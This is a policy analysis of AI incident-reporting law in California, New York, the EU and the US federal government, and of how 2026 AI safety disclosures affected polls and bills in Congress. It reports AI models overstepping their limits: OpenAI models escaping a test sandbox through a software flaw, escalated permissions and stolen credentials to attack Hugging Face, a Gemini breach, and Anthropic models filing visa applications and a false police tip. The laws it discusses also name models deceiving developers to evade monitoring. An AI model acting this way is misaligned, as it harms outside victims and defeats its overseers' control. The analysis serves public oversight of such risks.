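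The official terms "information sharing" and "incident reporting" can obscure how much the public learns. Workshop slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describe information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated government body. Both can work well without any information reaching the public.

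### What California makes developers publish

California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they look for catastrophic risks, what they do about them and how they use outside evaluators. Within 30 days of making an important change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons for the change. By the day they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report summarizing their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains this information meets the reporting requirement.

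The framework has some legal force, because the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework. That maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold. But the company decides what its framework promises. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no specific standards for these documents and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk.

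Developers may black out passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, as long as they describe the kind of material removed and explain why. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company can therefore often withhold information about a danger legally, even when it would be illegal to deny that the danger exists.

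Companies don't have to publish a model's test results until they release it. Letting their own staff use the model or giving outside testers access doesn't count as release, so a company can work for months with a model stronger than anything on the market without publishing test results. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose, but the state keeps these summaries confidential. The law therefore gives the public the least information about unreleased models, which are the models that employees told reporters in November were too dangerous.

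SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. It adds no protection for those who take the same concern to a newspaper or post it online.

### Which incidents California hears about

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

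- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this causes death or injury.
- A model contributes to a catastrophe, meaning a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control.
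- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behavior.

SB 53 requires a developer to report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. This would hold even if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model.

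Journalists can't obtain the incident reports through California's public records law, because SB 53 exempts them. The legislature reasoned that the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The office may pass them to legislators, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. From January 1, 2027, it must also send the legislature and the governor a yearly report of combined, anonymized information.

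If the first yearly report counted 12 incidents, citizens would learn that incidents happen, but probably not which companies were involved or whether the safeguards in their published frameworks had failed. Few companies are large enough to have models like these, so the office may have to leave out many details to keep the companies anonymous.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

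After OpenAI's models escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July 2026 that California's SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to tell the state about the incident. The article said this was because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

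The statute doesn't fully support either reason. An incident in which a model deceives its developer can qualify even if nobody is hurt. The exclusion applies only to that kind of incident, and only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to measure how well its models could hack inside a closed environment, not to find out whether they would deceive OpenAI or break out.

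KQED's conclusion may still be right. Because the attack caused no deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses, OpenAI would have had to report it only if its models had used "deceptive techniques" against the company, a phrase the statute doesn't define. By OpenAI's account, the models exploited an unknown flaw in an internal service, gained extra permissions and moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. This got them past OpenAI's controls, but a lawyer could argue that exploiting a software flaw is not deception. The models also used stolen credentials, which is closer to deception, but they used them against Hugging Face rather than OpenAI. Even if the models did deceive OpenAI, the company would have had to report the incident only if it also showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

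The developer is the first to decide whether an event qualifies for reporting. If it decides not to report the event, outsiders may never learn that there was a decision to question. They learned of this attack because Hugging Face detected and announced it on July 16, days before OpenAI said its models were responsible.

OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for behavior that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. This closely matches the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that OpenAI also saw a gap in the law.

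KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such escapes, and warned that other developers' silence didn't mean they had none. The caution was justified, because Google took roughly four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. By October, four developers had disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorized actions by AI agents, and about half had affected someone outside the company. The article puts the true number above 80, but that is a personal tally by its author, whose company sells security.

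A company's silence is reassuring only if people expect it to disclose bad news. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that a company has had a serious escape. Hearing nothing should lower your estimate to 33 percent if companies disclose half of their escapes, and to 9 percent if a well-enforced law makes them disclose 90 percent. Mandatory disclosure would therefore benefit careful companies too, because people would have more reason to believe their records are clean.

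### New York and the European Union

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that California's SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026. The table compares how the California and New York laws and the EU's AI Act deal with incidents.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
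|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| **Usual deadline** | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| **Who receives the report** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| **What follows for the public** | Anonymized yearly report from 2027 | Annual reports by the new office | No duty to publish incident reports |

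New York largely copied California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two laws define catastrophic risk the same way and require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The main difference is New York's shorter deadline, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, counts among the act's marked departures from California's law. An earlier version would have sent developers' reports to the state's attorney general instead of the new office, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law firm Davis Polk adds that the office can approve federal rules as an alternative standard for reporting incidents.

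A short deadline helps only if the company notices the incident. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, written before the final amendments, explains that the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Anthropic took 72 days to detect its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. The tip was far too minor to be reportable under either law, but if a reportable incident went unnoticed for as long, regulators in New York might not hear of it for 75 days after the event, and those in California for 87.

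The EU's strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

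The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It sets reporting deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Hugging Face attack fits the five-day category better than any of California's categories, because the five-day category covers breaches even if the models haven't injured anyone or deceived their developer. But it isn't certain that the reporting duty applied, since the act mainly concerns models on the European market and OpenAI had not yet released one of the models involved.

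Europeans may still hear little about incidents, because the act requires officials to protect confidential information. Companies that sign the code agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, but only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### The federal process

No federal law or rule requires American developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. The White House accord of September 2026 didn't create such a duty. That month, President Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, but Delo reports that leading companies in both countries don't yet give their governments the information the channel would need.

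The Trump administration began to build a reporting process in October, when it set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, the task force assigned Emil Michael, who leads on technology at the Defense Department, to develop "early warnings and systemized notifications to the government" of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

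It is not clear whether these notifications will be compulsory. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* reported that Jay Clayton, the head of the task force, cited Anthropic's visa applications as a reason it was considering mandatory reporting. But NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reported that the White House account of the first meeting mentioned no new laws or rules. In November, Michael described progress on national reporting standards. On December 3, officials and the companies that had signed the accord agreed on dates for auditors, internal controls and board reviews, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists no date for incident reporting.

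In October, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published guidance that defined a reportable event much more broadly than California did. Under the guidance, a control incident occurs when an AI agent significantly oversteps its operator's limits without being told to, even if nobody is hurt or deceived. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives examples such as making unauthorized payments, contacting outsiders and moving physical equipment.

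By this definition the Hugging Face attack was a control incident, because OpenAI had told its models to hack but not to leave the test. If the models had found the flaw and a monitor had stopped them just before they used it, that would probably have been a near-miss.

The document with the broadest definition therefore has the least legal force. Companies choose whether to report control incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA. They also choose what to tell the public, since the last of the ten recommended practices is to share details "where appropriate" and as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

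SB 53 could make federal guidance enforceable under California law. It allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept a federal document in place of California's own reporting rules if the document's standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chose the federal standard would then violate state law by failing to meet it. The October guidance may not qualify, because it leaves reporting voluntary. If a later version qualified, developers could report to the federal government without California receiving the reports.

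### Franker reports or better-informed citizens

Some information should stay confidential for a while. A public report about an unfixed security flaw would help attackers. Hoefer adds that a candid account of what failed and when engineers knew about it would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A company that expects its report to become public may therefore write a vaguer one, or decide that a doubtful case doesn't need to be reported.

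Developers' willingness to disclose matters most for near-misses. A near-miss usually has no victim who could reveal it, so regulators depend almost entirely on the developer to report it. Researchers at GovAI, an AI governance think tank, recommend that governments extend reporting to near-misses and find ways to encourage early, candid reports, according to Hoefer.

Confidentiality is one way to encourage candor, and the US government already uses it for ordinary cyberattacks. Most organizations report these attacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) voluntarily, and CISA can protect their reports from disclosure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

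Leniency is another. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian newspaper's summary of a Bloomberg story, reported in November that the White House task force had urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents. But Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* said the relief was for companies that suffer AI-driven attacks. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* supports Geller's version, describing efforts to get banks, energy companies and other critical services to come forward. AI developers may therefore not get this protection.

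Confidential reporting can leave officials better informed and the public less so. Suppose developers would report 90 of every 100 incidents in confidence, but only 40 if every report became public. The government would learn much more under confidentiality, but citizens would learn more only if officials released more than 40 of those 90 reports. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how much less candid developers would be if their reports were published. But California's SB 53 doesn't require the state to release any individual report, so citizens there would be better informed if every report became public, even if developers reported fewer incidents.

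Ziosi and colleagues, some of whom have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the reports, see SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for future policy. Confidential reports may be enough if legislators will write better rules once they have that evidence. But if they will act only under pressure from voters, confidentiality is a problem because voters can't see the evidence.

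A confidential system might even reduce that pressure. Voters who hear that companies must report dangerous incidents to the state may assume that someone is dealing with the problem, although they can't see the reports or what officials did about them. Governor Gavin Newsom raised a similar concern when he vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, arguing that it could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models.

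Governments could keep technical details confidential and still publish a short notice of each incident. California already requires companies to reveal data breaches, as KQED points out. The incident report under SB 53 needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Once the company had fixed any flaw, the state could probably publish most of that without helping attackers. Companies would still fear embarrassment and lawsuits, so they might report somewhat fewer borderline cases.

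The public would also learn of more incidents if developers told victims promptly, because an organization that knows an AI model has attacked it can warn the public itself. Hugging Face did this before OpenAI had said anything. The federal guidance recommends prompt notification but doesn't require it, and TechRadar's article reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there.

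## What followed the AI disclosures of 2026?

Between April and October 2026, Americans learned of several AI dangers within weeks of each other, while pollsters kept asking them about AI and Congress worked on a series of bills. Researchers can therefore check whether concern, support for rules, political action and new laws followed the disclosures, though showing that the disclosures caused them is much harder.

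### From Mythos to Hugging Face

In April, Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking skill alarmed national security officials. Kahn and Forlini report that it also worried financial regulators, who feared attacks on banks. The Trump administration had favored a hands-off approach to AI, but in June it issued the executive order on voluntary testing and imposed the temporary export controls. The controls came after Amazon found a way around the safeguards of Fable, the public version of Mythos, and ended two weeks later, once Anthropic had strengthened those safeguards. Around the same time, OpenAI said the government had asked it to delay the wide release of its model GPT-5.6 Sol.

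On July 16, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported that an AI agent acting on its own had broken into its systems earlier that week. The company suspected a leading AI developer but didn't know which one. On July 21, OpenAI said that its models had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face to complete the test. OpenAI called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

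OpenAI left a good deal out of its statement. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that John Schulman, a co-founder who has since left the company, wanted a detailed transcript and asked whether the main AI agent had known about the hacking that other agents did on its behalf. OpenAI also had not explained how its controls might have failed. It promised a technical report after its investigation but gave no date.

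In Shadmehr and Bernhardt's terms, OpenAI's statement was mostly bad news about the status quo, which should increase demand for rules. People didn't learn enough about the cause to judge whether a license or a required audit would have prevented the attack.

### The September warnings

The September disclosures were mostly forecasts by insiders. On September 12, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Dario Amodei published the essay calling for a slowdown. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with it. The next day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. On September 14, President Trump made the "hoax" remark and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

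These warnings seem to have reached more people than the Hugging Face attack in July did. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20. In it, 69 percent said they had followed the news about the companies' call for a slowdown. Some of them probably exaggerated, but most participants in the Engagious focus groups that summer had never heard of the July attack.

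In the same Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent thought a slowdown would be good and 13 percent thought it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 people taken on September 16–18, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it.

On September 28, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October, after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Readers could take this as evidence either that AI was becoming harder to control or that OpenAI's checks worked. On September 29, Trump and the six technology executives signed the White House accord. In October, Anthropic disclosed its models' visa applications and the false tip to the Philadelphia police. By then, no poll could show which of these events people were responding to.

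### Did people become more worried?

Wording affects poll results so much that only similar questions allow a fair comparison. Several pollsters asked in 2026 whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February result. YouGov (2026) asked the question about seven weeks before OpenAI's statement and again four days after it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports a late September poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC that asked whether AI was developing "too fast".

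| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Too quickly | About the right pace | Too slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | May 29–June 1 | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| YouGov | July 25–27 | 63% | 24% | 2% |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The share of people who thought AI was moving too fast hardly changed from February to September.

YouGov's two polls are the best test of the July disclosure, because the same pollster asked about the pace of AI just before and just after it. The earlier poll had 1,604 participants and the July poll had 1,559 (Weimer, 2026, *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*). With samples of this size, the true change was probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. OpenAI's disclosure may therefore have made a few more people think AI was moving too fast, but there was no large shift like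 the one after Three Mile Island.

In a YouGov poll on May 9–11, 71 percent said AI was moving too fast. YouGov describes that question as similar but not identical to the July one, so the lower July figure of 63 percent does not show that OpenAI's disclosure calmed people down.

Opinion may have shifted within political groups even though the total held steady. Between YouGov's two polls, the share who thought AI was advancing too quickly fell from 66 to 56 percent among Republicans and from 71 to 68 percent among Democrats, but rose from 59 to 65 percent among independents. These groups are smaller than the full sample, so chance could explain some of the changes. But AP-NORC's September poll also found a gap between the parties, with about three-quarters of Democrats and only about half of Republicans thinking AI was developing too fast.

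Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes another partisan change. Between late 2024 and summer 2026, the share with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans, but barely changed among the whole public. Some Republicans may be following Trump, who supports rapid AI development. If so, the same warning could alarm some voters while others dismissed it because they trusted their party's leader, leaving the national figure about the same.

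Belief that AI could endanger humanity also held steady. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on October 5, after the Hugging Face attack and the September warnings. Sixty-two percent of voters said AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk, roughly the same share as in August 2025. The October poll surveyed 3,526 registered voters, according to UDN's *對AI疑慮升高？* (2026).

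Some broader opinions of AI did become more negative. The September Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 39 percent of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 percent in August, though chance could easily explain a difference that small. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows a clearer change. The share who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026, close to its 2023 level of 40 percent. Among adults under 30, it rose from 36 to 47 percent.

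Gallup compares one year with the next, so people could have changed their minds well before the Hugging Face attack. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs also rose, from 73 percent in 2025 to 79 percent in 2026.

### Did more people want rules?

Most Americans already wanted more AI regulation before July. In an August 2025 Ipsos poll, 68 percent said the government should regulate AI to ensure public safety (*Most Americans support government regulation of AI*, 2025). In Quinnipiac polls, the share who thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 percent in April 2025 to 74 percent in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026). In a May Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 77 percent thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards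 ahead of innovation*, 2026).

The most detailed record comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, and 1,241 took part both times. It asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. The share who answered "too little" rose from 65 to 68 percent, which could be chance. The second survey ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI's statement, so it provides only a baseline for measuring the response to the July disclosure.

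In Annenberg's first survey, 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans said the government was doing "too little." ScienceBlog reported that the parties barely differed on this question, but Annenberg's detailed results show a 24-point gap. In the second survey, the shares rose to 80 and 58 percent, so most Republicans wanted the government to do more both times.

After the September warnings, the Reuters/Ipsos poll in October found that 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans supported stricter regulation. Annenberg's early-summer figures were very similar, but the questions differed, so the comparison doesn't show whether the warnings raised support or opinion stayed the same. None of these pollsters seems to have published results for the same question about regulation from just before and just after the July disclosure.

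In the October poll, which began the day after Trump and the executives signed the White House accord, 57 percent of voters said the administration wasn't taking AI risks seriously enough, or at all. The accord had not satisfied most voters, but we can't tell whether it had reassured some of them, because we have no earlier result for the same question.

### Jobs and data centers

Opposition to data centers rose sharply, but it began rising before OpenAI's statement. The share of Americans who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 49 to 61 percent between Annenberg's two surveys, a change much too large to be due to chance. Among Republicans, it rose from 39 to 54 percent. In YouGov's poll at the start of June, 60 percent opposed a data center in their community.

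Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey in which researchers asked 1,000 adults about data centers and had them explain their opposition in their own words. Environmental damage was the most common reason, cited by 28 percent of respondents. Another 15 percent mentioned the effect on their quality of life, and 10 percent mentioned utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed a general distrust of AI and the companies behind it, the reason that a disclosure about dangerous models is most likely to have influenced.

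Politicians were also trying to make data centers an election issue. MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reports that by early September, campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million that year on advertisements that mentioned data centers. Someone who became more hostile to AI that summer could have been responding to one of these advertisements, a higher electricity bill or news of the Hugging Face attack.

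Many people also fear for their jobs. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 percent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. People who want both will probably support "stricter regulation" in a poll whether or not they have heard of any safety disclosure.

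The disclosures may have affected which dangers people thought about. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos in which 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 percent of AI eliminating many jobs, and 33 percent of human extinction. Hacking was the danger that OpenAI's disclosure had made concrete. But without an earlier poll that asked about the same list, we cannot know whether hacking would also have ranked first in the spring.

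### Bills in Congress

Congress was already working on AI rules before OpenAI's statement. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced on June 25. The bill would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The department would then have 48 hours to report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders.

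The FRONTIER Act, the broadest of the summer's bills, had started even earlier. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft on June 4 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). They later split it so that different House committees could work on different subjects, and the part on catastrophic risks became the FRONTIER Act. They introduced the act on July 23, two days after OpenAI's statement, but it did not originate as a response to the attack, since the draft had come out seven weeks earlier.

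In September a bipartisan group of senators proposed a bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce new disclosure requirements on certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The table compares the main measures with the date of OpenAI's statement. WLRN describes all the House measures in the table except Moran's June bill.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | What it would do | Link to OpenAI's July 21 statement |
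|---|---|---|---|
| June 25 | AI Incident Reporting Act | Make developers report dangerous capabilities and incidents to the government | Introduced nearly four weeks earlier |
| July 23 | FRONTIER Act | Require audits, and let the government suspend development that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Developed from the June 4 draft |
| July 23 | AI Kill Switch Act | Make developers keep a way to shut their systems down | Introduced two days later, with Moran as a co-author |
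| September 3 | Ban on superintelligence (announced) | Permanently ban AI that can match or exceed human abilities | One sponsor had called the attack "extremely alarming" |
| September 9 | Stop Rogue AI Act (announced) | Have the standards institute NIST develop ways to find and control AI agents | Sponsors cited the attack |
| September 24 | Senate disclosure bill | Make certain AI companies disclose more | Unclear |

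The Stop Rogue AI Act has the clearest link to the disclosures. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, cited the Hugging Face attack as an example of AI systems carrying out cyberattacks without humans noticing or intervening. But as WLRN describes it, the bill would lead to guidelines on how organizations should track and monitor agents, a much weaker measure than the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend development.

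Representative Greg Casar also responded to the attack by calling for mandatory safety tests and mandatory disclosure of security incidents. In September, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders announced the proposed ban on superintelligence. Casar had been a vocal supporter of AI regulation before the attack, so it probably gave him a new argument rather than changing his view.

Politicians who already want a bill will cite the most vivid event they can, so it is hard to tell whether the event influenced them. But a real example can help them persuade colleagues who dismissed the danger as science fiction. Connor Leahy, who works for Control AI, a group that campaigns against the risks of superintelligence, told Kahn and Forlini that people in Washington were "already freaking out quite a bit" about the attack. Leahy wants AI rules, so he has reason to emphasize such reactions.

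By September, the House Science Committee had approved 11 bills from the June package, but despite the alarm, none had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act was still awaiting a hearing in another committee. On September 16, 107 Democrats asked Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. One of them, Sam Liccardo, argued that Congress had made the same mistake with social media by waiting for documented harm. The House recessed until after the midterm elections without holding the vote.

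### The midterms and after

On November 3, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put their majority at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They also say voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI, because more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice.

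The exit poll is weak evidence that voters wanted rules for AI models. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* presents the same results as answers about data centers alone. In that account, 23 percent of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. The economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy worried voters more.

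Voters may partly treat data centers as a stand-in for AI in general, since they are among the few parts of the industry that people can see. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a data center in their community, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to one. Someone who fears dangerous models and someone who fears higher water bills can both oppose a data center, so the exit polls can't show how many votes the safety disclosures influenced.

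Voters turned their opposition to data centers into binding rules much more directly. According to Talking Points Memo, they approved 40 of 41 ballot measures that limited construction. Maine adopted a 180-day moratorium on data centers and Ohio banned building them. Supporting such a measure takes a few extra seconds at the polls, and voters don't risk being the only person to turn up. The measures also covered buildings that did not yet exist, as did the limits on future nuclear plants that some states approved in 1980. But the data center measures do not regulate AI models, and a company can still train a dangerous model in another state.

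Proposals in Congress became stricter after the election. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan began reworking the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte's support. The June draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models, but the new version would override only weaker state laws. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement.

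By early December, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals, which the publication Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The revised FRONTIER Act would still set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two House Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions. None of the proposals is law, but all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

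Democrats can't pass these proposals alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both houses, which means about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member votes. Obernolte's support may therefore matter more to the FRONTIER Act than its stricter provisions would suggest.

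Lawmakers have become more interested in getting information about AI safety incidents. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate quickly when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised and tell Congress what happened. Democrats and outside groups have also signaled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Moran's June bill shows that this interest began before the Hugging Face attack, but the attack gave lawmakers a prominent example.

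### Separating the disclosure from the attack

To measure the effect of OpenAI's disclosure, we would need to know what would have happened if OpenAI had said nothing about the attack. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so people would still have known that an AI agent had broken into a company's systems. OpenAI's statement added that the agent came from one of the world's largest AI developers and had escaped during a test.

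Between July 16 and 21, the public knew about the attack but not who was responsible. A poll in those five days, repeated the following week, could have shown how much people's views depended on learning OpenAI's role. Annenberg stopped interviewing on July 19 and did not resume the next week, so its survey can't show this.

The effect of Amodei's September essay on public opinion is hard to isolate, even though the essay was a forecast and no new attack prompted it. Coxon had resigned shortly before, other executives endorsed the essay the same day, and Trump rejected the warnings two days later. Any change in opinion after the essay could have come from one of these events.

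The Rutgers survey could still provide better evidence about July. The researchers questioned 5,154 people between July 5 and August 1, and 59 percent said the government should regulate AI strictly, while 25 percent preferred minimal regulation. The share who were angry about AI had risen from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent. The published figures combine answers given before and after OpenAI's statement.

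If people answered at an even pace, splitting the answers by date would give about 2,900 from before July 21 and about 2,000 from after it, enough to detect a change of around 4 percentage points in support for strict regulation. People who answer an online survey early may differ from those who answer late, so the researchers would need to weight each group separately to match the population.
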